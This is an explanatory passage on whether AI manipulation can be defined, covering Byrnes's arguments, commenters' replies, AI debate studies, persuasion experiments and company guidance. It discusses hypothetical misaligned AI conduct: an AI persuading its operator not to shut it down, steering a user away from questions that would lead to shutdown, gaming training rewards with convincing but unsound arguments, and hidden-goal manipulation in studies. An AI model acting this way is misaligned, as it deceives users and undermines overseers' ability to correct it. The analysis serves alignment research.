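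This picture affects whom people hold responsible. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, they trace the press back to Bob's will instead of hers. If an AI talks its operator out of shutting it down, they think it has undermined his will, though it never touched the off switch. Byrnes's argument starts from this habit of tracing:

1. People call an act manipulated when they trace its cause to someone else's will and not to the person's own.
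2. The tracing can stop at a person's own will only if they treat that will as having no causes.
3. Everyone's desires do have causes, including biology, upbringing and other people, and an AI that models people well will represent those causes.
4. The better its model, the less sense the AI can make of a difference between what the donor does of her own will and what her surroundings lead her to do.
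5. An AI's motives attach to the concepts it uses to understand the world, so a wish to avoid manipulating people may stop limiting its plans.

In the donor's case, the AI can trace an 80 percent gift back to the footage from the battery shed and a 10 percent gift back to parents who never mentioned hens, so neither gift begins with her. Byrnes compares the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks. That person can choose not to think about where the rocks will end up, but has no concept of letting the rocks fulfil themselves.

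Byrnes recognises that mistaken intuitions can be harmless. The moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, yet NASA engineers can still plan lunar flights. But he finds the comparison discouraging, because the engineers plan with physics, and their intuition about the moon has no influence on the route. An AI might likewise keep talking about manipulation in the usual way while planning with a model in which the concept had no role. People have built science and government with these mistaken intuitions, however, and Byrnes sees some hope that a young AI might form the same ones and do enough to get the world through the most dangerous period before it outgrew them.

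The five steps combine claims about whether the concept is coherent, whether an AI would learn it, and whether the AI would act on it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A historian who doesn't believe in witchcraft can learn to predict whom a seventeenth-century court would have convicted of it, without letting the idea guide her own life. A con artist understands lying and does it anyway. So an AI might disregard the concept of manipulation even if it is coherent, or might learn to avoid whatever people call manipulation even if the concept is incoherent.

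### What survives without free will

One commenter on the essay describes deception using only beliefs and preferences. An AI tells a person something false or incomplete, which predictably gives her a false belief. She then acts on it in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This description doesn't require a will without causes, because all her beliefs have causes and only some of those causes mislead her. If the AI tells the donor that hens feel no pain, a better model of her makes the deception easier to identify, since the AI can work out what she would have done without the false belief. Step 4 therefore looks wrong for deception.

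Another commenter suggests defining "wanting" through control theory, the engineering study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it keeps reducing the gap between the actual temperature and its setting. An engineer can describe it this way even while knowing what causes every click. Byrnes agrees that a muddled concept can have a closely related precise one, but thinks it pointless to argue about whether the two are the same. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended a deterministic version of free will in 1984 but wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have abandoned the term.

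A precise concept close to manipulation would still have to cover the cases that matter, and changes of value are the difficult ones. Byrnes considers Demski's idea of "Vingean agency", which treats something as an agent if an observer can predict its ends better than the actions that lead to them. Agency then depends on what the observer doesn't know. That doesn't rule the idea out, since temperature depends on this too and would be of no use to someone who could track every particle. But brainwashing leaves this kind of agency intact, because someone whom an AI has brainwashed into loving paperclips may pursue them through clever, unpredictable plans. Demski also accepts that agents in this sense vanish as the observer's understanding approaches its limit, which is when the person whose values are being learned would most need protection.

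A third commenter would let an AI change someone's plans through honest predictions, much as Harms would, but would also let it change what she likes if she explicitly consents first. The commenter would probably agree to start enjoying salads more than burgers, but would want the AI to ask first. This rule doesn't depend on an uncaused will either, though like Harms's it needs an AI that can tell a change in someone's plans from a change in what she likes.

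Byrnes's conclusion is also more modest than his title suggests. In reply to the commenter who described deception, he says he wanted readers to be open to the possibility that manipulation has no precise definition. People can be almost certain that "sock" refers to something real without being able to define it, but he thinks they shouldn't assume the same about "manipulation". His argument about free will supports that caution but doesn't show that every definition must fail, so he goes on to examine the candidates one by one.

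### Labels that follow approval

Byrnes also argues that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. This would be true even if nobody believed in an uncaused will. He thinks the two points fit together, because people regard motives they like as their own and unwelcome ones as urges that interfere with their will. For example, a donor who is glad that she now cares about hens will say that she has seen the truth, while her friend who raises money for the children's hospital will say that the campaigners manipulated her.

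We can test how much a label like "manipulative" depends on approval of the cause by changing the cause and keeping the method. Suppose the AI showed the donor footage of a children's ward, edited to have just as strong an effect. Someone who calls this informative but calls the hen footage manipulative is responding to the cause, while someone who objects to a false caption in either film is responding to the method. Most people would probably object to lying whatever the cause, but their judgment of appeals to emotion will often depend on it.

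Where approval decides whether influence counts as manipulation or counsel, an AI that approves of its own goal can regard any influence that serves it as counsel. Byrnes thinks people do this too. In his view, most people who become good at predicting how to change others' desires take full advantage of this skill, and think of what they are doing as inspiration or charismatic leadership. They sincerely wish not to manipulate anyone, but this wish has little effect on what they do.

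### Cooperating parts of a mind

A commenter named John thinks the best argument that non-manipulation does have a natural definition comes from how a general intelligence would have to work. It solves a problem by dividing it into smaller ones, and it may hand each to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy could often make better progress by taking over another copy and replacing its goal, but an AI whose parts kept doing this would never finish a complicated plan. Any capable AI must therefore have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and John guesses that different minds would converge on much the same method. He admits he can't say what it is.

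Byrnes replies that human minds don't have such separate parts. Suppose he has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater to wear that evening. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. He doesn't solve the problem by ceasing to care how he looks, because the wish to look nice stays at the back of his mind while he thinks about the dryer. He compares planning to viewing a large painting, where a person looks at one part at a time but interprets it in the context of the rest. An AI could similarly keep its supervisor's wishes at the back of its mind and drop any idea that would bother him. Byrnes regards this as the plan many people already have in mind, not as a new definition.

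John answers that one part would be more likely to take attention from the others than to delete their goals. He says this does happen to people, who get absorbed in a subtask and forget what it was for. Byrnes thinks they usually notice afterwards that they missed their real goal, and learn from it. Another commenter thinks John's puzzle remains even for a mind that works on one task at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may set herself a reminder, but she won't consider making herself vomit so that she's hungrier and buys more. Explaining why she is willing to influence her later self in one way and not the other might show what non-manipulation is.

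If John is right, an AI would acquire some concept of non-manipulation whatever its designers did, but it might not be the concept the donor needs. When one part of an AI gives another part a task, the task is definite, so it is clear what would count as overwriting it. The donor has no such definite goal, because she is asking how much hens should count.

Byrnes makes a similar objection to Jacob Cannell. He reads Cannell as expecting AI to learn how to protect its own power from manipulation and then to do the same for people. Byrnes replies that an AI that wants paperclips will resist manipulation simply because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Unlike people, it isn't trying to discover what it wants. Cannell disputes parts of this reading but agrees that the problem is real. He says an AI devoted to increasing people's power might find that manipulating them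 was the best way to do it, and that parents face a similar conflict with their children.

The AI would also need a reason to apply the rule to its dealings with others. An army may depend on honest reports between its own units and still deceive the enemy.

### Norms that move

Byrnes became interested in manipulation because of a difficulty in his own work. He is studying whether designers could give an AI two drives modelled on human ones. "Sympathy Reward" makes it want people to feel pleasure and not pain. Alone, it might produce an AI that straps everyone to a table and keeps them on heroin. "Approval Reward" is meant to prevent that, because in people it leads to pride, respect for others' preferences and a willingness to follow social norms.

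In May 2026 Byrnes worried that the first drive would eventually win. The AI could follow every norm in force while its conduct slowly shifted them towards a world of nothing but pleasure. It might not intend this, and it would tell itself throughout that it was giving helpful advice. Researchers call a related problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers forbid one plan, the AI adopts the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. In Byrnes's version, the AI's own behaviour also changes what the rule covers.

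An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose people accept advice as counsel if it raises the hens' share by no more than 5 percentage points, and that each year they come to accept a tenth more than they have got used to. An AI that always goes up to the limit will be raising the share by

$$5 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 13$$

points after ten years, and by about 54 points after twenty-five. It will have broken today's norm within a year, but it will never have broken the norm in force at the time.

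*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* partly addresses worries about the AI's concepts by arguing that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, provided they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. An AI could then refuse to lie, or to exploit a person's grief, without having any general idea of manipulation. But the essay accepts that this leaves some standard concerns unanswered, including the one about the nearest unblocked strategy.

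Byrnes later changed his mind about how serious the problem is. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he argues both sides, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist repeats the argument from May and adds that human culture has drifted over the centuries with hardly any forethought. The optimist replies that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AI could plan ahead, and the part of it that cares about norms could plan as well as any other part. On this view, the AI would notice that its behaviour was gradually changing people's judgment, see this as bad, and oppose it.

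The optimist also argues that Sympathy Reward must have a workable strength. If it is strong enough, the AI will pursue pleasure at any cost, and if it is weak enough, it will have no effect, so somewhere in between it should matter without overriding everything else. The pessimist more or less concedes this but says nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to treat the problem as intractable in principle, although the problem could still occur in practice. This changes his view of whether an AI's motives would hold, but it doesn't provide the definition of manipulation he was looking for in May.

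Designers would still have to decide whether the AI's standards may change. If the standards can change, nobody can be sure what the AI will later want. Fixing them now rules out moral progress, and the fixed standards may break down as technology and knowledge change. In the example above, holding the AI to the 5-point limit would stop the drift, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a stricter limit if people came to think 5 points was too much. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable at first sight, but notes that people already face this dilemma without AI. He leans towards letting values change, as human values do now, and relying on the AI's foresight to preserve the ones it cares about.

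Training on examples that people have labelled honest or dishonest has a similar problem. If the training never stops, the AI will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If the training stops, what the AI learned may take on a different meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

### Leaving the line to human judgment

Designers could give up on defining manipulation and have the AI rely on what people consider acceptable. Byrnes discusses one such idea, from Christiano's work in the 2010s, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026). It describes an AI that doesn't lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to. Such an AI might avoid manipulation for the same reason, without a theory of what manipulation is.

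A commenter on the May essay thinks this would be good enough. The commenter agrees that there is no sharp line between manipulation and help, because people's long-term values aren't settled, but thinks people can draw the line for themselves. The donor would tell an AI that follows instructions not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Suppose the AI wants a future with a lot of pink ponies. It would have to tell her that it had been describing possible futures in ways that made ponies sound appealing, and she could allow or forbid this. The commenter thinks that if an honest AI still persuaded her to want ponies, then ponies must be among the many things she could be happy with.

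Another commenter objects that the donor in this story is not a reliable judge. Beforehand, she may think that an AI searching for the most effective influence she wouldn't object to would end up manipulating her badly. But once the AI was influencing her, she would see nothing wrong. The AI could steer her away from asking the question that would lead her to shut it down, or get someone else to ask it. It could also commit in advance to less alarming behaviour, so that an honest answer would reassure her.

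The defender replies that this treats the donor's judgment as an alarm that the AI is trying not to set off. If the AI really wants to avoid what she would call manipulation, it will use all its intelligence to notice such influence, and it could get round the rule only by fooling itself. So the two commenters disagree mainly about the AI's motives. The AI has a reason to search for the few manipulative messages that the donor would fail to recognise only if it wants ponies.

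The defender accepts that it is hard to produce this motive by training an AI to have good values of its own, since avoiding manipulation would have to outweigh everything else the AI wanted. An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions would only need to be told not to manipulate people. The objector thinks current training would probably also leave such an AI with a desire for positive feedback. The AI would then want the donor's approval instead of the ponies, and would have a reason to search for messages that won that approval.

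In July Byrnes took a similar view of corrigible assistants. If an AI wants people's immediate approval, he expects sycophancy, and if it wants their eventual approval, he expects brainwashing. He doesn't think it's enough for the AI to want to see itself as helpful either, because most people don't consider it helpful to keep pressing someone who would rather agree to disagree. He now prefers, with little confidence, an AI that behaves like a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would take pride in understanding things and explaining them honestly, and would tell people its conclusions even if they didn't want to hear them.

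He bases this on his own experience of honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him, but that fear would do little to restrain an AI clever enough never to expect to be caught. He notices, though, that he worries about it even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he hardly minds annoying people when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is motivated mainly by pride in being honest and correct, and he traces that pride to a dislike of feeling confused. He hopes to give an AI the same dislike, because an AI that learned honesty from people's approval would probably find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

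This motive would discourage lying, but the AI would still try to change people's minds. In Byrnes's debate with himself, the optimist says that such an AI could probably convince people of anything, so a mistake in its design would be fatal. The pessimist replies only that a mistake in designing a corrigible AI would be fatal too.

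## Can people judge moral arguments from a highly persuasive AI?

The honest, argumentative AI that Byrnes prefers would try to change people's minds, and some plans for advanced AI depend on this. Designers who doubt that an AI can extrapolate people's values without talking to them may prefer to let people reflect for themselves. The AI would supply evidence and arguments, and people would improve their values by deciding which to accept. A ban on persuasion would prevent this, and the loss could be large. For example, if keeping hens in cages is a serious moral mistake, the donor may need to hear an argument before she recognises it.

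The plan works only if people can tell a sound moral argument from one that merely convinces them. Even an AI that sincerely wants to help could reach a mistaken view about what people owe to hens and argue for it so well that nearly everyone agrees. People might then write the mistake into their laws and build it into later AI systems, until hardly anyone doubted it enough to look for the error.

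*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from when GPT-3 was a leading language model, considers a similar case, in which developers solve alignment in a narrow sense but people still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection. It suggests that persuasive technology may be most dangerous then. The essay guesses that persuasion is about a tenth as serious a threat as the usual alignment failures, but calls it serious enough to be worth working on.

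### Rewarding whatever convinces

Suppose developers try to make an AI good at moral philosophy by having it write arguments and training it on professional philosophers' ratings of them. This rewards the AI for arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be the correct ones. The same problem exists in other subjects, but there people can often check the answer in another way. For example, an engineer can check a claim about a bridge's strength by loading the bridge until it breaks. People have few independent ways to check moral claims.

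An example with invented numbers shows what the training would favour. The AI can write in two styles, and its conclusions are right 60 percent of the time. A plain argument convinces 70 percent of philosophers when its conclusion is right and 20 percent when it is wrong. A polished argument convinces 90 percent either way. If the AI earns a point for every philosopher it convinces, the plain style has an expected score per philosopher of

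$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

and the polished style scores 0.90. The AI will learn to write polished arguments, and the philosophers' agreement will then say nothing about whether it is right.

Developers could try to fix this by taking away a point whenever the AI convinces someone of a conclusion that is provably wrong. The plain style would then score 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34 and the polished style 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18, so the AI would learn to write plainly. But developers can apply the penalty only where they know the answer. They would have to train the AI on subjects like mathematics and hope that it also argued plainly about ethics. It might instead learn to recognise the questions developers can check and keep the polished style for the rest. The training would also teach the AI which arguments fool people, even though the aim is for it to avoid them.

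Another option is to accept only arguments that the AI can prove. This would protect people from bad logic, but a proof needs premises, and the donor mostly has trouble deciding which premises to accept.

### Philosophy written to persuade

The donor will also hear arguments from other people's AIs. Suppose a friend sends her an essay on why hens matter more than she thinks, and his AI has chosen every sentence for its effect on her. Essays like this may persuade her of a false view, but ignoring them all would cut her off from her friends' moral thinking, including the parts that are right.

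Her own AI could warn her that the essay is one-sided, and that a different essay would have convinced her of the opposite. But a very persuasive AI can probably write a convincing case against a sound conclusion too, so the warning would apply to almost everything she reads and wouldn't help her tell good essays from bad ones. If she asks for the counterarguments, she exposes herself to a second persuader. Her friends may also stop sending her arguments if they expect her AI to talk her out of them.

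One reply is that an AI capable of writing such an essay should be able to recognise one, as Christiano argued about manipulative messages. This may be so, but knowing that someone wrote an essay to persuade doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true, since even a charity with a good cause can hire a copywriter.

*Risks from AI persuasion* describes how this could affect whole societies. People who fear manipulation by a rival group's AI have a reason to keep themselves and their children away from anything that contradicts their ideology. In the extreme case, isolated groups would each hold on to their own beliefs and lose the ability to reflect on moral questions together. According to the essay, truthful AI would not be a complete remedy, because developers trying to ensure truthfulness may lock in their own biases and assumptions.

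### Debate between AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. Developers can then use the verdicts as a training signal.

Suppose two AIs are debating whether hens suffer when they can't build nests. One says they do, and cites an experiment in which hens pushed through a heavy door to reach a nest box. The other replies that there was food behind the door. The donor couldn't review all the research herself, but the debate has given her a narrower question that she can look up, which is whether there was food behind the door.

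The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. A false claim conflicts with the evidence somewhere, so its defender has to support it with more false claims, and the opponent needs to expose only one. If this is right, honesty is the best strategy for both AIs, and training will encourage it. But training may reward a skilled liar instead if judges have biases that a debater can exploit.

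In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how debate affects people's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Each participant picked a statement before and after reading a debate. The five experiments with human judges had 507 participants in total.

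Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement, whether true or false, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy did not change significantly in that condition (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). A donor who consults one persuasive AI is in much the same position as the consultancy judges.

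Even after the improvement, people were wrong about 42 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Some of the improvement may come from people who guessed both times, since guessing again would bring a group that started at 41 percent accuracy closer to 50. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was far from significant (p = 1.0). Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the researchers combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting.

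An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar but smaller effect for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent.

The evidence on AI judges is less consistent. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5 percent accurate with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found no comparable gains for AI judges in most of their settings. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this could be due to chance.

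Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when an AI judge will benefit from hearing a critic. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In these, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are few, and that they don't know whether the result extends to subjects where answers are hard to verify.

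### Where moral questions strain the method

All these experiments check the judges' verdicts against known correct answers. Nobody knows how much a hen's pain should count, so researchers can't run the same test on the donor's question. They can measure whether a debate changes her mind, but not whether it makes her more likely to be right.

The assumption about false claims is also less plausible here. Suppose one AI argues that equal pains matter equally, and the other that people owe more to one another than to animals. They may agree on all the facts and still disagree. Each can challenge the other's principle with an awkward case. The first might ask whether a stranger's pain matters less because he lives abroad, and the second whether the donor would save two hens from a fire before one child. The donor can respond by giving up the principle or by accepting the uncomfortable conclusion,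 and reasonable people do both. So an objection that would refute a factual claim may not refute a moral principle, and the AI with the more moving example may win the debate.

A judge's biases are also harder to correct for. The AI arguing for the hospital has an undeserved advantage if people unfairly favour their own species, and the AI arguing for the hens has one if people are too easily moved by pictures of suffering. Developers could adjust for these biases only if they already knew roughly how much hens should count. Two copies of one AI may also share a philosophical mistake, in which case neither can point it out.

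Debate could still help the donor with the parts of her question that she can check. If one AI corrected only her estimate of what £100 does for hens, the other would have an incentive to correct her estimate for the hospital. Each AI could also show her where the other's position contradicts itself. She would then know the facts and the main objections on each side, but she would still have to decide for herself how much hens should count.

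### What makes an AI persuasive

How much people need this help depends on how persuasive AI is, which several large experiments have measured. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to move them towards a position the researchers had chosen, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

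The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction. Larger models were more persuasive, but training aimed at persuasion could matter more than size. One method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used another model, trained on earlier conversations, to choose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

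The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent as accurate. But when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

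The falsehoods may not be what persuaded people. One model, told to invent information, made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think inaccuracy may be a by-product of trying to supply as many claims as possible.

The next set of experiments compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions. The experts included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid these debaters to study the topics in advance. They also offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive experts.

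| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but didn't close it. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to their length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

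Participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also linked to a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence.

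### Manipulative tactics and their results

These experiments mostly told AIs to persuade people with information or rewarded them for doing so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also studied manipulation. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that presented one side of the argument. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, they gave it the goal without suggesting tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

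The table shows how many of the participants who began on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the AI supported. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investments, and instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference there. The instruction did matter for health supplements, where the AI given only a goal did no better than the cards. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the AI's replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and casting doubt on other sources of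 information with more. These correlations don't show that either tactic caused the difference. The AI judge that counted the tactics was also much less reliable on borderline cases.

This means an AI with an agenda could change the donor's views a lot without doing anything she would recognise as manipulation. A rule that forbade only guilt trips and scare stories would not have prevented most of the measured effect on policy and investments.

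### Changed answers and changed values

None of these results proves that an AI changed anyone's basic values. The participants gave different answers to survey questions, signed petitions or gave away small sums. Someone who comes to support a housing policy after reading 37 claims about it may care about the same things as before but have new beliefs about what the policy would do. This explanation is rather likely because information was important in these experiments. Similarly, the AI told people what their gifts to Save the Children would achieve, which would give someone who already cared about children a reason to give more.

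Burtell and Woodside (2023) distinguish opinions from attitudes. An opinion is how a person usually answers a particular question, and an attitude is her inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. They note that the most dangerous effects of persuasion often come from changed attitudes, which are closer to what people do. But even a changed attitude can depend on a belief. The donor may avoid eggs from caged hens only because she thinks the cages hurt them.

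The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers found no evidence that those who had talked to the AI gave more of it than the others. We would expect this fading if most people's values had not changed. But the effects came from one or a few short conversations, and people may talk to an AI every day for years.

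To measure a change in values, researchers would have to hold beliefs constant. They could tell people to assume that a hen and a child feel the same pain, ask which matters more, and repeat the question months after a conversation with an AI. That would be closer to the donor's question than a survey about housing. An AI's advantage also might not be as large on such questions, because citing many facts helps less in a dispute about principles.

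### Accepting a conclusion one can't assess

Suppose the AI is right that the hens should get 40 percent. It gives the donor an argument too long and difficult for her to assess, and she accepts the conclusion because the AI is usually right. She now gives the correct amount, but she may have lost some of her epistemic autonomy, since she did little of the reasoning herself.

This would matter even if she didn't value thinking for herself. She can't apply a conclusion she doesn't understand to a new case, such as fish. If the AI later makes a mistake, perhaps because someone has tampered with it, she will probably accept the mistake too. And she can't explain her view to her brother well enough for him to find a flaw in it.

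An obvious reply is that people already rely on experts. The donor takes medicines whose chemistry she doesn't understand, and she would be foolish to refuse them until she did. If such reliance is compatible with autonomy, it is hard to see why relying on an AI about ethics should be different.

The difference may be that the donor can check a doctor's advice. Patients get better or they don't, and she can ask someone trained elsewhere for a second opinion. She has no comparable record of success for moral advice. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how people could come to trust an AI on such questions anyway. An assistant sounds wise and gives people everyday information that they can see is correct. They then ask it questions whose answers they can't check, and eventually let it decide what news they see. The donor may trust her AI because it got her tax relief right, but that is weak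 evidence that it is right about hens.

But people do take moral advice from one another, and often should. A friend with good judgment may see that the donor is being unfair to her brother before she does. She can rely on the friend partly because she knows his blind spots and hears from other friends who have different ones. If millions of people take advice from the same few AI systems, they lose some of this protection.

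A small calculation shows why. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, an AI has a 90 percent chance of finding it, and each of 101 people, thinking independently, has a 60 percent chance. If everyone defers to the AI, they are all correct 90 percent of the time. If they think for themselves and vote, the majority is correct about 98 percent of the time, although each person is a worse judge than the AI. Real people don't reach their views independently, so the advantage would be smaller. If people were biased and each had only a 40 percent chance of being correct, the majority would be correct only about 2 percent of the time, and everyone would do better to defer. The calculation supports independent thinking only where people are more often right than wrong, and on moral questions nobody can easily tell whether they are.

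The persuasion experiments also raise a problem for autonomy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats persuasion as rational if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, but this test means little if people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An AI that gives the donor 37 claims in 15 minutes may respect her reasoning in every sentence and still leave her no chance to use it. Developers could limit how much their models write on contested subjects, and the experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that this would make the models less persuasive. But the experiment doesn't show that people would judge the remaining claims any better.

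### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have to give their models some instruction about influence even though manipulation has no settled definition. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI bars them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It lists selective emphasis, hiding relevant facts, and refusing to discuss a controversial subject as possible forms of steering.

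This is closest to a ban on aims. The model may give the donor information that changes how she divides her money, as long as it isn't trying to get her to divide it in a particular way. The document also differs clearly from a ban on effects, which treats silence as harmless, because under the document a refusal to talk about hens could count as steering. It shares the usual weakness of a ban on aims, since nobody can directly observe a trained model's aims.

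Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says more about the means of persuasion. Claude may try to change people's beliefs with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution accepts that people will rely on AI, but says it matters whether they would endorse this reliance on reflection.

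That last question makes it the closer of the two to an endorsement standard. It is stricter than Tarsney's standard because it restricts both the means of persuasion and the result. Before showing the donor a clip that appealed to her feelings, Claude would have to consider whether those feelings were a fair response to conditions in the shed, as well as how the clip would change her views.

Neither company bans effects on people's values altogether. Their documents describe what the companies want, and a model may behave differently.
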